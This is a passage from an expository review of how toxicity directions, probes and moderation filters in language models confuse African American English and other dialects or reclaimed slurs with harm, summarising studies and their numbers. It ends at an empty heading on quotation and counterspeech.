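In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately drew about 90% of their examples from one of five topic groups. The mean-based direction then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with that topic's own direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the vector's component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. The same correction could be applied to dialect with a good estimate of m_D, but where m_D and m_H overlap, it would also remove some of the harm component.

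Another remedy is to pair each harmful text with a harmless one in the same dialect, so that the dialect cancels when we subtract. Balancing the share of AAE in the two label groups has the same effect on v, and in the two-property model it works even if the labels are biased. But in practice a labeler probably reacts to particular words and spellings rather than to AAE as a whole, and those would still be more common in the texts labeled toxic after balancing.

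### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that harm adds the same vector in both dialects. If it doesn't, we can treat harm in AAE and harm in standard English as separate properties, each with its own vector. The same arithmetic as before then gives

v ≈ 0.55 m_H,standard + 0.14 m_H,AAE + 0.14 m_D

The direction would mostly represent harm in standard English, because most of the harmful texts are written in it. It would represent African American English (AAE) itself as much as harm in AAE.

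*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found some evidence of such differences in the small models it studied. The direction for truth among affirmative statements and the one among negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. The affirmative direction ranked true affirmative statements above false ones almost perfectly, but ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. A single direction computed from both kinds of statement worked on negated statements too.

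The evidence is less clear for toxicity. Karlekar and colleagues split the toxicity direction into a part shared by all the groups that the texts were about and a correction for each group. The corrections improved detection in GPT-2 but worsened it in Ministral-3B, a newer model, where the shared part alone reached 87.2% accuracy, compared with 79.8% with the corrections and 78.3% for the difference in means. The groups were the targets of the statements, not the speakers, so the result doesn't show whether models represent harm differently in AAE.

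Properties may also combine in ways that a sum misses. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a method for breaking activations into features that allows for interactions between them. In selected examples, its directions changed what GPT-2 wrote where directions from a purely additive method had no effect. Interactions add terms to v but don't otherwise change the derivation. They can make a probe copy the labeler more closely, though. If the activations contain a separate signal for "harmful and in AAE", the ideal probe's output is

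0.05 + 0.85 H + 0.20 D − 0.20 HD

which is exactly the labeler's rate of toxic labels for each kind of text.

It is also uncertain how specific m_D is to dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared nine models' activations on standard texts with their activations on the same texts written in dialect or with generic noise added. Dialect and noise shifted the activations by similar amounts. The comparison measured only similarity to the standard text, so the two shifts may have been in different directions. But if their directions overlap, a toxicity direction that contains m_D could also give higher scores to text with typing errors.

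Finally, a concept may have several usable directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed directions for 36 behaviors from seven types of prompt. Different prompt types gave clearly different directions for the same behavior, but these directions steered about equally well. Rotation alone therefore doesn't prove a labeling error, and one also has to show what the direction rotated toward.

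### A direction for the answer instead of the reasoning

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, showed this in an extreme case. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct short logic problems in which a statement either follows from some facts ("entailment") or conflicts with them ("contradiction"). The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right about nearly all the entailments and wrong about all 4,957 contradictions.

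Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the mean activation for problems the model got wrong from the mean for those it got right. Every label was accurate, but nearly all the successes were entailments and nearly all the failures were contradictions, so the result was roughly the difference between the two answers rather than a direction for good reasoning. They call this the label-outcome confound. In terms of the small model, L records success, D records which answer is correct, and the weight of m_D is close to 1, its maximum.

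Steering with this vector only on the contradiction problems raised accuracy on them from 0% to 100%. But when Yuan and Vlachos applied it to 500 entailment problems, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and 298 answers became false contradictions. The vector changed the model's answers without changing its reasoning. Applying it only where the model writes its final answer had the full effect, while applying it only during the preceding reasoning had none.

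Computing the direction from the main axis of variation in the activations instead led to nearly the same collapse, to 44.2%. The confound is in the examples, so changing the method doesn't remove it. It is unclear how bad the collapse is at other steering strengths. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but their results table shows perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at several strengths below the one they used.

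Yuan and Vlachos also found that a vector computed from randomly shuffled success and failure labels still flipped the model's answers. In the small model, random labels give v = 0. In a finite sample, however, chance leaves a small nonzero vector, which tends to lie along the axis where the activations vary most. Here, that axis separates the two answers. Yuan and Vlachos rescale every vector to the same length before using it, so even a tiny vector ends up shifting the activations strongly. They attribute the result to the confound itself, but rescaling a chance difference may be part of the explanation.

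Measures of how well a direction separates the examples don't reliably catch such a confound. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) built artificial activations from a known true direction plus random features unrelated to the labels, and found that directions that separated the examples better were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.91). But a feature that correlates with the labels, as the answer did here, improves the separation while turning the direction away from the concept.

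### Probes that use features they don't need

A probe can pick up a correlated feature even when the labels are correct and the concept alone predicts them perfectly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for max-margin probes, which choose the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if the groups are perfectly separable and training continues long enough without regularization.

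Four invented texts show how this happens. The first number is hostility, and the second is +1 for AAE and −1 for standard English:

| Text | Activation | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly hostile, AAE | (1, 1) | Harmful |
| Very hostile, standard | (3, −1) | Harmful |
| Mildly friendly, standard | (−1, −1) | Harmless |
| Very friendly, AAE | (−3, 1) | Harmless |

Hostility alone separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones, and each group has one text in each dialect. A probe that uses only hostility has a boundary at distance 1 from the two mild texts. A probe that weights hostility and dialect equally has a boundary at distance 1.41 from all four texts, so the max-margin method selects it. That probe would classify a slightly friendly AAE text at (−0.5, 1) as harmful. The difference in means is (4, 0), which has no dialect component. Here the simpler method gives the cleaner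 direction, the reverse of the earlier example.

The proof depends on the extra feature correlating with the labels among the examples nearest the boundary. This can happen even when the dataset as a whole is balanced.

Kumar and colleagues checked the consequences in RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They trained classifiers that did not use a given concept, such as whether a sentence contains words like "nobody" and "never", and then repeatedly removed the directions that probes found for it. Removing only the concept should not have reduced the classifiers' accuracy, but on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data. On two collections of tweets, one of them labeled by the author's race, accuracy fell below 60%. Removing many directions of any kind would cause some of this decline. But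 on the contradiction task, the classifier remained accurate when the concept and the task were uncorrelated, which suggests that the probes' directions had contained features of the task.

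## Dialect mistaken for harm

The labeler in the worked example flagged 25% of harmless texts in African American English (AAE) and 5% of those in standard English. These rates are made up, but an early study found a wider gap. In 2019, Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had marked as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among test tweets that the workers had not marked as offensive, the classifier marked 46% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, the kind more typical of white Americans.

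The classifier was scored against the workers' labels, so these mistakes are in addition to any the workers made. The mistakes did not show in its overall accuracy, which was higher on AAE tweets (94%) than on white-aligned ones (88%), presumably because the workers had marked most of the AAE tweets as offensive and the classifier usually labeled them the same way.

### Early evidence from tweets

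The workers' labels also followed dialect. Nobody had recorded who wrote the tweets, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model that had learned which words are typical of neighborhoods with different racial makeup. The more a tweet looked like AAE, the more likely it was to carry the label "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42). For "hate speech" the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.06. A direction that contrasts the offensive tweets with all the others would therefore contain a good deal of AAE, while one that contrasts the hate speech with all the others would, if anything, point slightly away from it. Researchers could call either one a toxicity direction. (Contrasting the hate speech with only the harmless tweets would bring AAE back in, because the harmless tweets contain so little of it.)

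Sap and colleagues then tested whether workers would label tweets differently if they knew more about the speaker. They showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups, and five people in each group judged each tweet. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% among workers who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those who considered race.

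So missing information caused some of the flags, but the new labels may not have been more accurate. The sample deliberately included tweets from the toxic categories, and some of the flags that disappeared may have been right. Sap and colleagues also point out that people may hold back from flagging tweets to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of their workers were white.

The problem appeared with more than one group of annotators. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five collections of tweets, then ran all five on tweets by people who mostly wrote AAE or mostly wrote white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the 25,000-tweet collection classified 17.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the others. A classifier trained on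 another collection, which feminist and anti-racist activists had labeled, also flagged more of the AAE tweets as sexist (2.3%, compared with 1.2% of the others).

Part of these gaps could reflect real differences in what people tweeted, since nobody had labeled the test tweets for abuse. As a partial check, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", most gaps narrowed and some reversed. For example, the classifier trained on the 25,000-tweet collection classified 57.8% of the AAE tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. But among tweets with "b\*tch", a classifier trained on a larger collection classified 7.4% of the AAE tweets and 2.7% of the others as hate speech, a bigger ratio than on tweets in general.

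The way researchers collected the tweets made the problem worse, through a sampling correlation rather than a labeling error. The 25,000 tweets came from a search for terms in a hate speech lexicon, and some of the terms that turned up most often are common in AAE, so the search returned too much AAE.

Swear words seem to explain much of the effect, but not all of it. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words such as "butt". The share that a classifier flagged as offensive fell from 96% to 64%, still more than twice the 28% it flagged among AAE tweets in general. The classifier flagged tweets with habitual "be" and similar forms about as often as other AAE tweets, so grammar appeared to matter little within AAE. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that measuring what the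 grammar contributes would require comparing these tweets with the same sentences in standard grammar.

### The same prompts in six varieties of English

Newer classifiers have the problem too. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a Detoxify classifier, gave AAE text an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard text, and an average identity hate score 8.8 times that of standard text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found a similar weakness in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. They were about 4% less accurate on average with AAE.

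The audit of image-generator filters by Kim and colleagues has the most detailed current numbers. They took 4,616 prompts in standard English (2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless) and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five dialects, producing 23,080 dialect prompts. Each rewrite kept the label of its original, so reactions to dialect could not affect the labels. The table shows the percentage of prompts that three filters flagged.

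| Variety | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 71.6 | 3.8 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 88.1 | 8.1 | 52.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 76.1 | 2.8 | 45.2 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 74.1 | 8.6 | 41.9 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 69.4 | 1.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 73.2 | 6.5 | 41.7 | 25.4 |

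NSFW-T's results for AAE look much like those of a direction that contains some dialect. In the two-property model, AAE adds the same amount to the score of every text, harmful or not. AAE raised NSFW-T's average score by 0.13 on harmful prompts and 0.14 on harmless ones. Chicano English doesn't fit this pattern, because it raised scores by only 0.05 on harmful prompts but by 0.23 on harmless ones. However, harmful prompts that already score close to 1 have little room to rise.

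LatentGuard instead converts a prompt into a point in a learned space and flags the prompt if that point is close enough to any harmful concept on a list. Writing prompts in AAE moved them closer to those concepts. Most of the resulting increase in flags was on harmful prompts, which the filter is supposed to catch, although Kim and colleagues call the increase over-flagging. The filter caught 52% of harmful prompts in AAE and 37% in standard English, while false positives rose from 3.8% in standard English to 8.1% in AAE.

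OpenAI's moderation tool made the opposite error, missing more harmful prompts in four of the dialects than in standard English. It flagged at most about 0.2% of harmless prompts in any variety. A smaller test with other languages showed the same pattern, with the tool detecting 31.9% of harmful prompts in Standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian. A direction computed from this tool's labels might therefore give dialect a negative weight, and a monitor using it would miss threats in AAE that it would catch in standard English.

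### Dialect or just unfamiliar text?

A filter might react to any text that looks unlike its training data. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to each standard prompt until the misspelled version was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured distance in the embedding space of CLIP, the model that reads prompts for many image generators.

Typing errors matched to AAE by their CLIP distance from the original text changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by 0.03 percentage points, while AAE raised it by 16.8, so unfamiliarity evidently wasn't the cause. Unfamiliarity explains more for the other filters. Typing errors account for 3.1 of the 4.3 points by which AAE raised LatentGuard's false positives, and for 2.8 of the 4.6 points of harmful prompts that OpenAI's tool missed in Jamaican English. The matching is imperfect, because two texts equally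 far from the original in CLIP may not be equally far for a filter that uses another model.

The results for Indian English also suggest that the filters do not flag nonstandard text in general. Harmless prompts in Indian English differed from the originals almost as much as those in AAE did, yet NSFW-T flagged them no more often than standard ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters associate toxicity with features of marginalized dialects in particular. The lower false-positive rate for Jamaican English is hard to reconcile with this conclusion, unless the filter never learned to associate anything with Jamaican English spellings.

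*The Dialect Tax* left unclear whether dialect and random noise move activations in the same direction or only by the same amount. Kim and colleagues compared the directions in CLIP's space and found that dialect shifts were slightly less similar to typing-error shifts than typing-error shifts were to each other. The differences in cosine similarity were only 0.02 to 0.12, so the two kinds of shift may overlap considerably.

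### Training data without dialect

A filter can learn to penalize dialect even when none of its training texts are mislabeled. Kim and colleagues trained the same kind of model as NSFW-T only on standard prompts. It classified 95% of test prompts correctly, but its false-positive rates on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The gap varied a lot across ten training runs, which suggests that the filter's treatment of dialect depended partly on chance.

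Something similar could happen with a concept direction. If all the examples are in standard English and the labels are correct, the difference in means is simply m_H, with no dialect term. A harmless AAE text still gets the score

m_D · m_H / ‖m_H‖

African American English (AAE) leaves a text's harm score unchanged only if the vector it adds to the model's activations is perpendicular to the vector that harm adds. If the two vectors happen to point partly in the same direction, every AAE text scores higher than it otherwise would, and inspecting the labels would not reveal why.

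When each of the six varieties made up a sixth of the training data, the gap disappeared. Even 1% of dialect prompts reduced it to about 0.1 points. This is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. The harmful prompts came from a benchmark of risky prompts and the harmless ones from photo captions that GPT-5.4 had expanded with phrases like "35mm lens", so a filter could do very well just by recognizing the style. More importantly, the labels were right, as in Klein's experiment. Balancing doesn't correct wrong labels, so someone would have to relabel those texts.

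### A guardrail that was mostly unaffected

Not every safety method penalizes dialect. Kim and colleagues also tested two guardrails that change the image instead of blocking the prompt, and counted how often each one made the image a much worse match for a harmless prompt. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt's representation, did so for 20.2% of standard prompts and 43.6% of AAE ones. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image away from harmful concepts during generation, did so for 1.0% of standard prompts and 0.6% of AAE ones.

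Both guardrails receive the prompt through the same text encoder, so a dialect shift in that encoder doesn't necessarily lead a guardrail to penalize the dialect. The image generator also treated the dialects similarly. Without a guardrail, switching dialect changed the average toxicity scores of its images by less than two points on both a 100-point scale and a 500-point scale.

But Safe Latent Diffusion may seem fair partly because it prevents so few harmful images. Of the harmful AAE prompts that produced images flagged by a classifier when no guardrail was on, 87.5% still did so with Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 3.3% with PromptGuard. A second classifier put the figures at 64% and 11%. Safe Latent Diffusion's results also varied somewhat with dialect. The share of images that the second classifier still flagged was 12 percentage points lower for harmful prompts in Jamaican English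 than for the standard versions.

### Dialect mistaken for anger

Emotion classifiers make similar errors. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 875 tweets from Los Angeles that people had labeled for emotion, about half of them with many features of AAE. Three African American annotators who speak AAE labeled the AAE-heavy tweets. Among tweets labeled as not angry, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, detected anger in 60% of the AAE-heavy ones and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often, but its error rate was still 2.8 times as high on AAE-heavy tweets as on the others, and it missed joy four times as often in them.

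Three of the study's choices affect these numbers. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo's score reached 0.05, and this very low cutoff helps explain why both rates are so high. The AAE-heavy tweets had one or two annotators each, while the others had more than three on average, from a mixed group, so the two rates were measured against somewhat different standards. Three people also can't represent all speakers of AAE, which is why the team calls its labels "silver" rather than gold. Still, the four strongest models all erred in the same direction on anger, by factors of 2.3 to 2.8.

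The annotators' labels help explain the pattern. In-group annotators marked more of nearly every emotion in AAE than out-group annotators did, apart from disgust, but their labels depended less on profanity. The labels from the models and the out-group annotators were more strongly related to features such as the n-word and "ass" used for emphasis, and the models agreed more with the out-group annotators on joy, anger and disgust. A researcher who used out-group labels both to find and to test an anger direction would probably judge it quite accurate.

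### A direction for dialect itself

The dialect direction from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* is good evidence that models represent dialect in a form that a toxicity direction could pick up. The researchers computed it as a difference in means over 7,000 pairs, each a real AAE tweet and a language model's translation of it into standard English. They then added it to the activations at four layers of each model, chosen for their strong influence on the model's preference between dialects.

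Given the start of an AAE tweet and two possible continuations, the unsteered models chose the AAE continuation 30% to 44% of the time. Steering raised the rate by 18 to 24 points in all six models. With standard English contexts, steering changed their choices by no more than 3 points. In a blind comparison of texts for 200 AAE contexts, native speakers found the steered text a better match to the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered text in 10%. They flagged the steered text as exaggerated 5% of the time, compared with 35% for the unsteered text.

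The vector also affected sentiment judgments, which should not depend on dialect. Phi-4 gave an AAE tweet and its standard version the same sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral) in 74% of pairs before steering and 86% after. So the model's representation of dialect influences how it judges sentiment, and may well influence how it judges toxicity too. One could check this by computing the cosine similarity between the dialect direction and a toxicity direction from the same layer.

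The dialect direction is a difference in means, so it also includes other differences between the tweets and their polished translations, probably including profanity, informality and abbreviations. The native speakers' judgments suggest that much of it is dialect. But if the translator regularly softened insults, the direction would also contain some real hostility, and subtracting it from a toxicity direction would remove that hostility too.

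### What machine-translated dialect can show

With natural tweets, it is hard to tell whether a classifier reacted to the dialect or to what the person said. Translating standard English prompts into dialect by machine keeps the content roughly constant. To check this, Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the dialect prompts back into standard English. An LLM judge gave the original and the back-translation the same harmfulness rating in 95% of cases, and a separate model judged that 98% of the pairs had the same content. Changes in meaning can therefore explain little of the increase in NSFW-T's false positives.

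These checks don't show whether anyone talks like that, and no native speaker reviewed the prompts. In one AAE version, GPT-5.4 turned a jump trick into "a sick jump trick and stuff", which is informal but hardly distinctive of AAE. Back-translation can hide such problems because a good translator will turn a caricature and authentic dialect into the same standard sentence. The audit shows how filters react to GPT-5.4's version of each dialect. They could block real speakers more or less often, since natural AAE may have features that GPT-5.4 leaves out, and people may use fewer dialect features when they write to an image generator.

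*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also translates its standard versions of tweets back into AAE, so natural AAE can be compared with machine-made AAE. The difference hardly mattered for Gemma-3. But for Llama-3.1-70B, 47% of the original tweets had the same sentiment label as their standard versions, and only 28% had the same label as both the standard version and the back-translation. For the other 19%, only the back-translation received a different label. An audit of that model could therefore give quite different results depending on whether it used natural or machine-made AAE.

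This team started from real tweets, so at least the AAE is authentic and only the standard English text is artificial. Three native speakers also reviewed 2,000 of the examples. But this method only works where people have already written suitable texts, and there are few natural AAE prompts for image generators.

### Dialect standing in for race

Researchers sometimes use dialect as a label for race, often because most texts come without information about the author. But many African Americans don't use African American English (AAE), or use it only in some situations, and many people who use it are not African American. In one collection of tweets whose authors had reported their race, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between being African American and the estimated share of AAE in the tweets.

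Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, built a "race" vector from texts in AAE and white mainstream English, some of them machine-translated, and used it to audit models for racial bias. In one task, a model decided whether to convict a defendant based only on a statement the defendant had made. They compared four ways of varying race: writing the statement in AAE, stating the defendant's race, steering with this dialect-based vector, and steering with a second vector built from texts people wrote from the perspective of a given racial identity. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants or under steering toward the "Black" end. The text columns are in percentage points, and the vector columns show how strongly the conviction rate responds to steering.

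| Model | Statement in AAE | Race stated | Dialect vector | Identity vector | Cosine similarity of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 | 0.84 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 | 0.70 |
| Saul-7B | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 | 0.58 |

Cyberey and colleagues see the agreement between the vectors as a sign that their method is more robust than changing the text. The similarities are high for vectors with thousands of dimensions, and they suggest that these models' representations of dialect and racial identity overlap considerably. But people asked to write from another racial perspective may well imitate a dialect, so some of the agreement could come from dialect in both sets of texts. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, the dialect vector had more than four times the effect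 of the identity vector, though the two came from different layers and had different scales.

The column for stated race is the strongest evidence against calling the dialect vector a race vector. All four models convicted defendants less often when the prompt said they were Black, but more often when the models were steered toward AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* summarizes a similar finding from earlier research by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but negative ones when only dialect suggested it. An auditor who used the dialect vector to measure the effect of race would get the opposite sign from one who stated the defendant's race in the prompt.

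## Reclaimed slurs, quotation and other harm that depends on context

"Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming when an adult stranger sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless when the child's older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston made up this pair for *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Only the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation differ, and a filter without that information can't distinguish the two cases. This problem is different from penalizing dialect, where a filter reacts to something it should ignore.

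### When the text can't settle the question

In *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), the correct label is a function of three things: the text, the speaker's intent, and the context, such as the speaker's role. A labeler who sees only the text has to give the same message the same label every time. Suppose a message is harmful in a share p of the cases in which people send it. The best possible rule calls it harmful if p is above one half, and errs in a share

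min(p, 1 − p)

of cases. The average of this quantity over all messages is the lowest error rate that any method can reach from the text alone. A larger model can't get below it, because it computes its activations from the same text.

The share of uses that are attacks also varies from place to place. A phrase containing a slur might be an attack 80 times out of 100 on a general forum, but only 5 times out of 100 on a forum run by the group the slur targets. The best text-only rule for the general forum always flags the phrase and is right 80% of the time. On the other forum, the same rule is wrong 95% of the time. A direction computed from the general forum's comments would still reflect that forum's odds when used on the other one.

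Even with correct labels, a direction can't separate harmful from harmless uses of the same message, because every copy has the same activation and so gets the same score. If the message makes up an equal share of the harmful and harmless examples, its activation cancels out of the difference in means and doesn't pull the direction either way. If the labeler sees only the text and marks every copy as toxic, the message also pulls the direction toward itself.

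Labelers also make mistakes when the text itself shows whether a slur is hateful. HateCheck, a public test suite that Röttger and colleagues released in 2021, has 3,728 short English cases written to test particular abilities. One hateful case is "That's only natural for a queer like you", and a harmless one is "We fought hard for queer rights". A reader can tell these apart without knowing the speaker. A labeler who flags both is ignoring the words around the slur. A better labeler could fix that, but no relabeling would separate the sibling's message from the stranger's.

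Most real posts fall somewhere in between, because people's writing contains hints about who they are, such as their dialect. A slur for Black people is probably more often friendly in a sentence full of African American English (AAE) than in one without any. So although dialect shouldn't make a text look toxic, a system that ignored it completely would lose some evidence that a slur is harmless.

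### Reclaimed slurs

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity-scoring service. Sabadin and colleagues recount that a significant number of the queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Dias Oliva and colleagues attributed this to "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that drag queens exchange, partly as practice in coping with real hostility.

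HateCheck found the same weakness in the same year, in tests of two classifiers and two commercial moderation services. All four classified most of the harmless reclaimed slurs as hateful, with accuracy between about 18% and 40%, but they handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues think the difference arises because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but very few friendly slurs.

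Language models have improved on these cases, though unevenly. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 got 71% of the reclaimed slurs wrong on average and Flan-T5 got 48% wrong. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four much newer models, whose balanced accuracy on HateCheck (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) was between 0.95 and 0.97. Reclaimed slurs caused many of the remaining false alarms. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 13 of the harmless statements about Black people (10.4%) and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but 8 of the 13 were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On sentences that were identical except for the group, its false-alarm rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people.

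HateCheck's cases are short and clear, and newer models may have seen them in training. Real posts are harder to judge, even for people. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 annotators labeled 300 posts, a hundred each for the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word. Each annotator belonged to the community targeted by the slur in the posts they labeled. They said whether they would want each post reported as hate speech if its author belonged to that community, and whether they would if the author did not.

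The table shows how well annotators agreed on whether a slur was reclaimed (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It also shows the average gap between the share of annotators who wanted a post reported and Perspective's score for "identity attack".

| Slur | Agreement on reclaimed use | Gap if author is in the community | Gap if author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
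| f-word | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were far closer to annotators' judgments of outsiders' posts than of insiders' posts, and none was below 0.40. A direction computed from these scores would in effect treat every author as an outsider. The size of the gaps between the scores and the judgments means little by itself, because Perspective's scores don't measure the share of people who object. Inflated scores would also be closer to the outsider figures, which are higher because annotators wanted more of the outsiders' posts reported.

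The annotators disagreed considerably among themselves. Two people gave opposite labels to a tweet saying "B\*tches want a lemonade moment so bad", because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Chance and colleagues gave the annotators no training, recruited them through groups for AI researchers, and chose posts that Detoxify had scored as very toxic or not toxic. They don't claim that the annotators represent their communities. Still, the results suggest that in-group annotators often won't agree on a single correct label, especially if they can't see who is speaking.

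### Eight systems on the same posts

In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to test four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective. Most of the models date from 2024. The correct answer was the annotators' majority vote on whether the slur was reclaimed. The systems' agreement with that vote, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, and only with extra definitions in the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly all the derogatory ones.

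The low figures partly reflect the labels and the prompt, not just the systems' judgment. Annotators agreed with each other most about the b-word and least about the n-word, and the systems' agreement with them followed the same pattern. If people agree no more than chance would produce, their majority vote is close to arbitrary and no system can match it reliably. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt didn't mention this. A system could therefore take the author for an outsider, judge the post sensibly on that basis and still be marked wrong.

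Several systems don't classify whether a slur is used in a derogatory way, so Chance and Chang had to convert their outputs. Llama Guard 3 returns "safe" or "unsafe", ShieldGemma gives the probability that a text violates a policy, and WildGuard classifies whether a text is a harmful request to a chatbot. Chance and Chang counted any flag as "derogatory". But a post can use a slur affectionately and break a rule for another reason, and Llama Guard classified a few f-word posts as sexual content. WildGuard's result shows that it would label these posts very badly, but not that it judged every slur to be derogatory. The results for Omni-Moderation are harder to interpret, because the paper describes it as returning scores but also reports written explanations from it.

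### What a definition in the prompt changes

ShieldGemma reads its policy from the prompt, so Chance and Chang could add a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. F1 combines precision P, the share of posts called reclaimed that really are, with recall R, the share of reclaimed posts that the system finds:

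F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The added statement mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Posts above 0.5 count as derogatory, so lower probabilities move some posts into the reclaimed group. This raises F1 because most of the posts are reclaimed and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them. Calling every post reclaimed would raise F1 further, to 0.74, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1.

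Subtracting the same amount from every post's probability, like raising the threshold, would not change the posts' ranking. The drops for the n-word were nearly equal (0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones). For the b-word, the probability fell more for derogatory uses (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). Chance and Chang conclude that the statement didn't help ShieldGemma distinguish the two. The overall average drop was somewhat larger for reclaimed uses, so a small improvement in ranking is possible. But a researcher who labeled training texts this way would also move some real attacks into the non-toxic group.

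The four general-purpose models received a longer prompt that defined both uses and told them to assume that the author belonged to the community. This prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. Because it added the definitions and the assumption together, we can't tell whether the improvement came from clarifying the rule or from supplying a missing fact about the author.

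### Adding the author's profile

*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes a competition, MultiPRIDE, in which entrants had to decide whether tweets in Italian, Spanish and English used LGBTQ+ terms in a reclaimed way. One track provided only the tweet, and the other added some of the missing information, such as the author's profile.

*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) added a component trained to recognize signs of LGBTQ+ affiliation in the tweet and biography, but it didn't improve performance. With it, the average F1 was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler model, and the differences were within the noise. Both models took the biography as input, so the comparison doesn't show how much the biography helps.

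An author's biography can also fail to show whether a slur is reclaimed. One Spanish tweet with a reclaimed slur says roughly "I woke up more *marica* today than on any other day", and the author's profile mentions only being an architect in Popayán, Colombia. The best clue is that the speaker applies the word to themselves. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) reports that its system's mistakes in English mostly involved irony, hypothetical statements and theoretical discussion of slurs. Knowing the author's identity would not always resolve these cases. Members of a community can also insult one another with the slurs used against them.

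Some datasets leave out the hardest cases. For *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), Denitto and Savoldi collected 1,024 sentences with queer slang from Urban Dictionary. They excluded truly ambiguous sentences because the site has no reliable information about who wrote them. Excluding them is reasonable for testing whether models know what the words mean, but a direction could do very well on the remaining sentences and still fail whenever the speaker's identity matters.

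### Quotation and counterspeech

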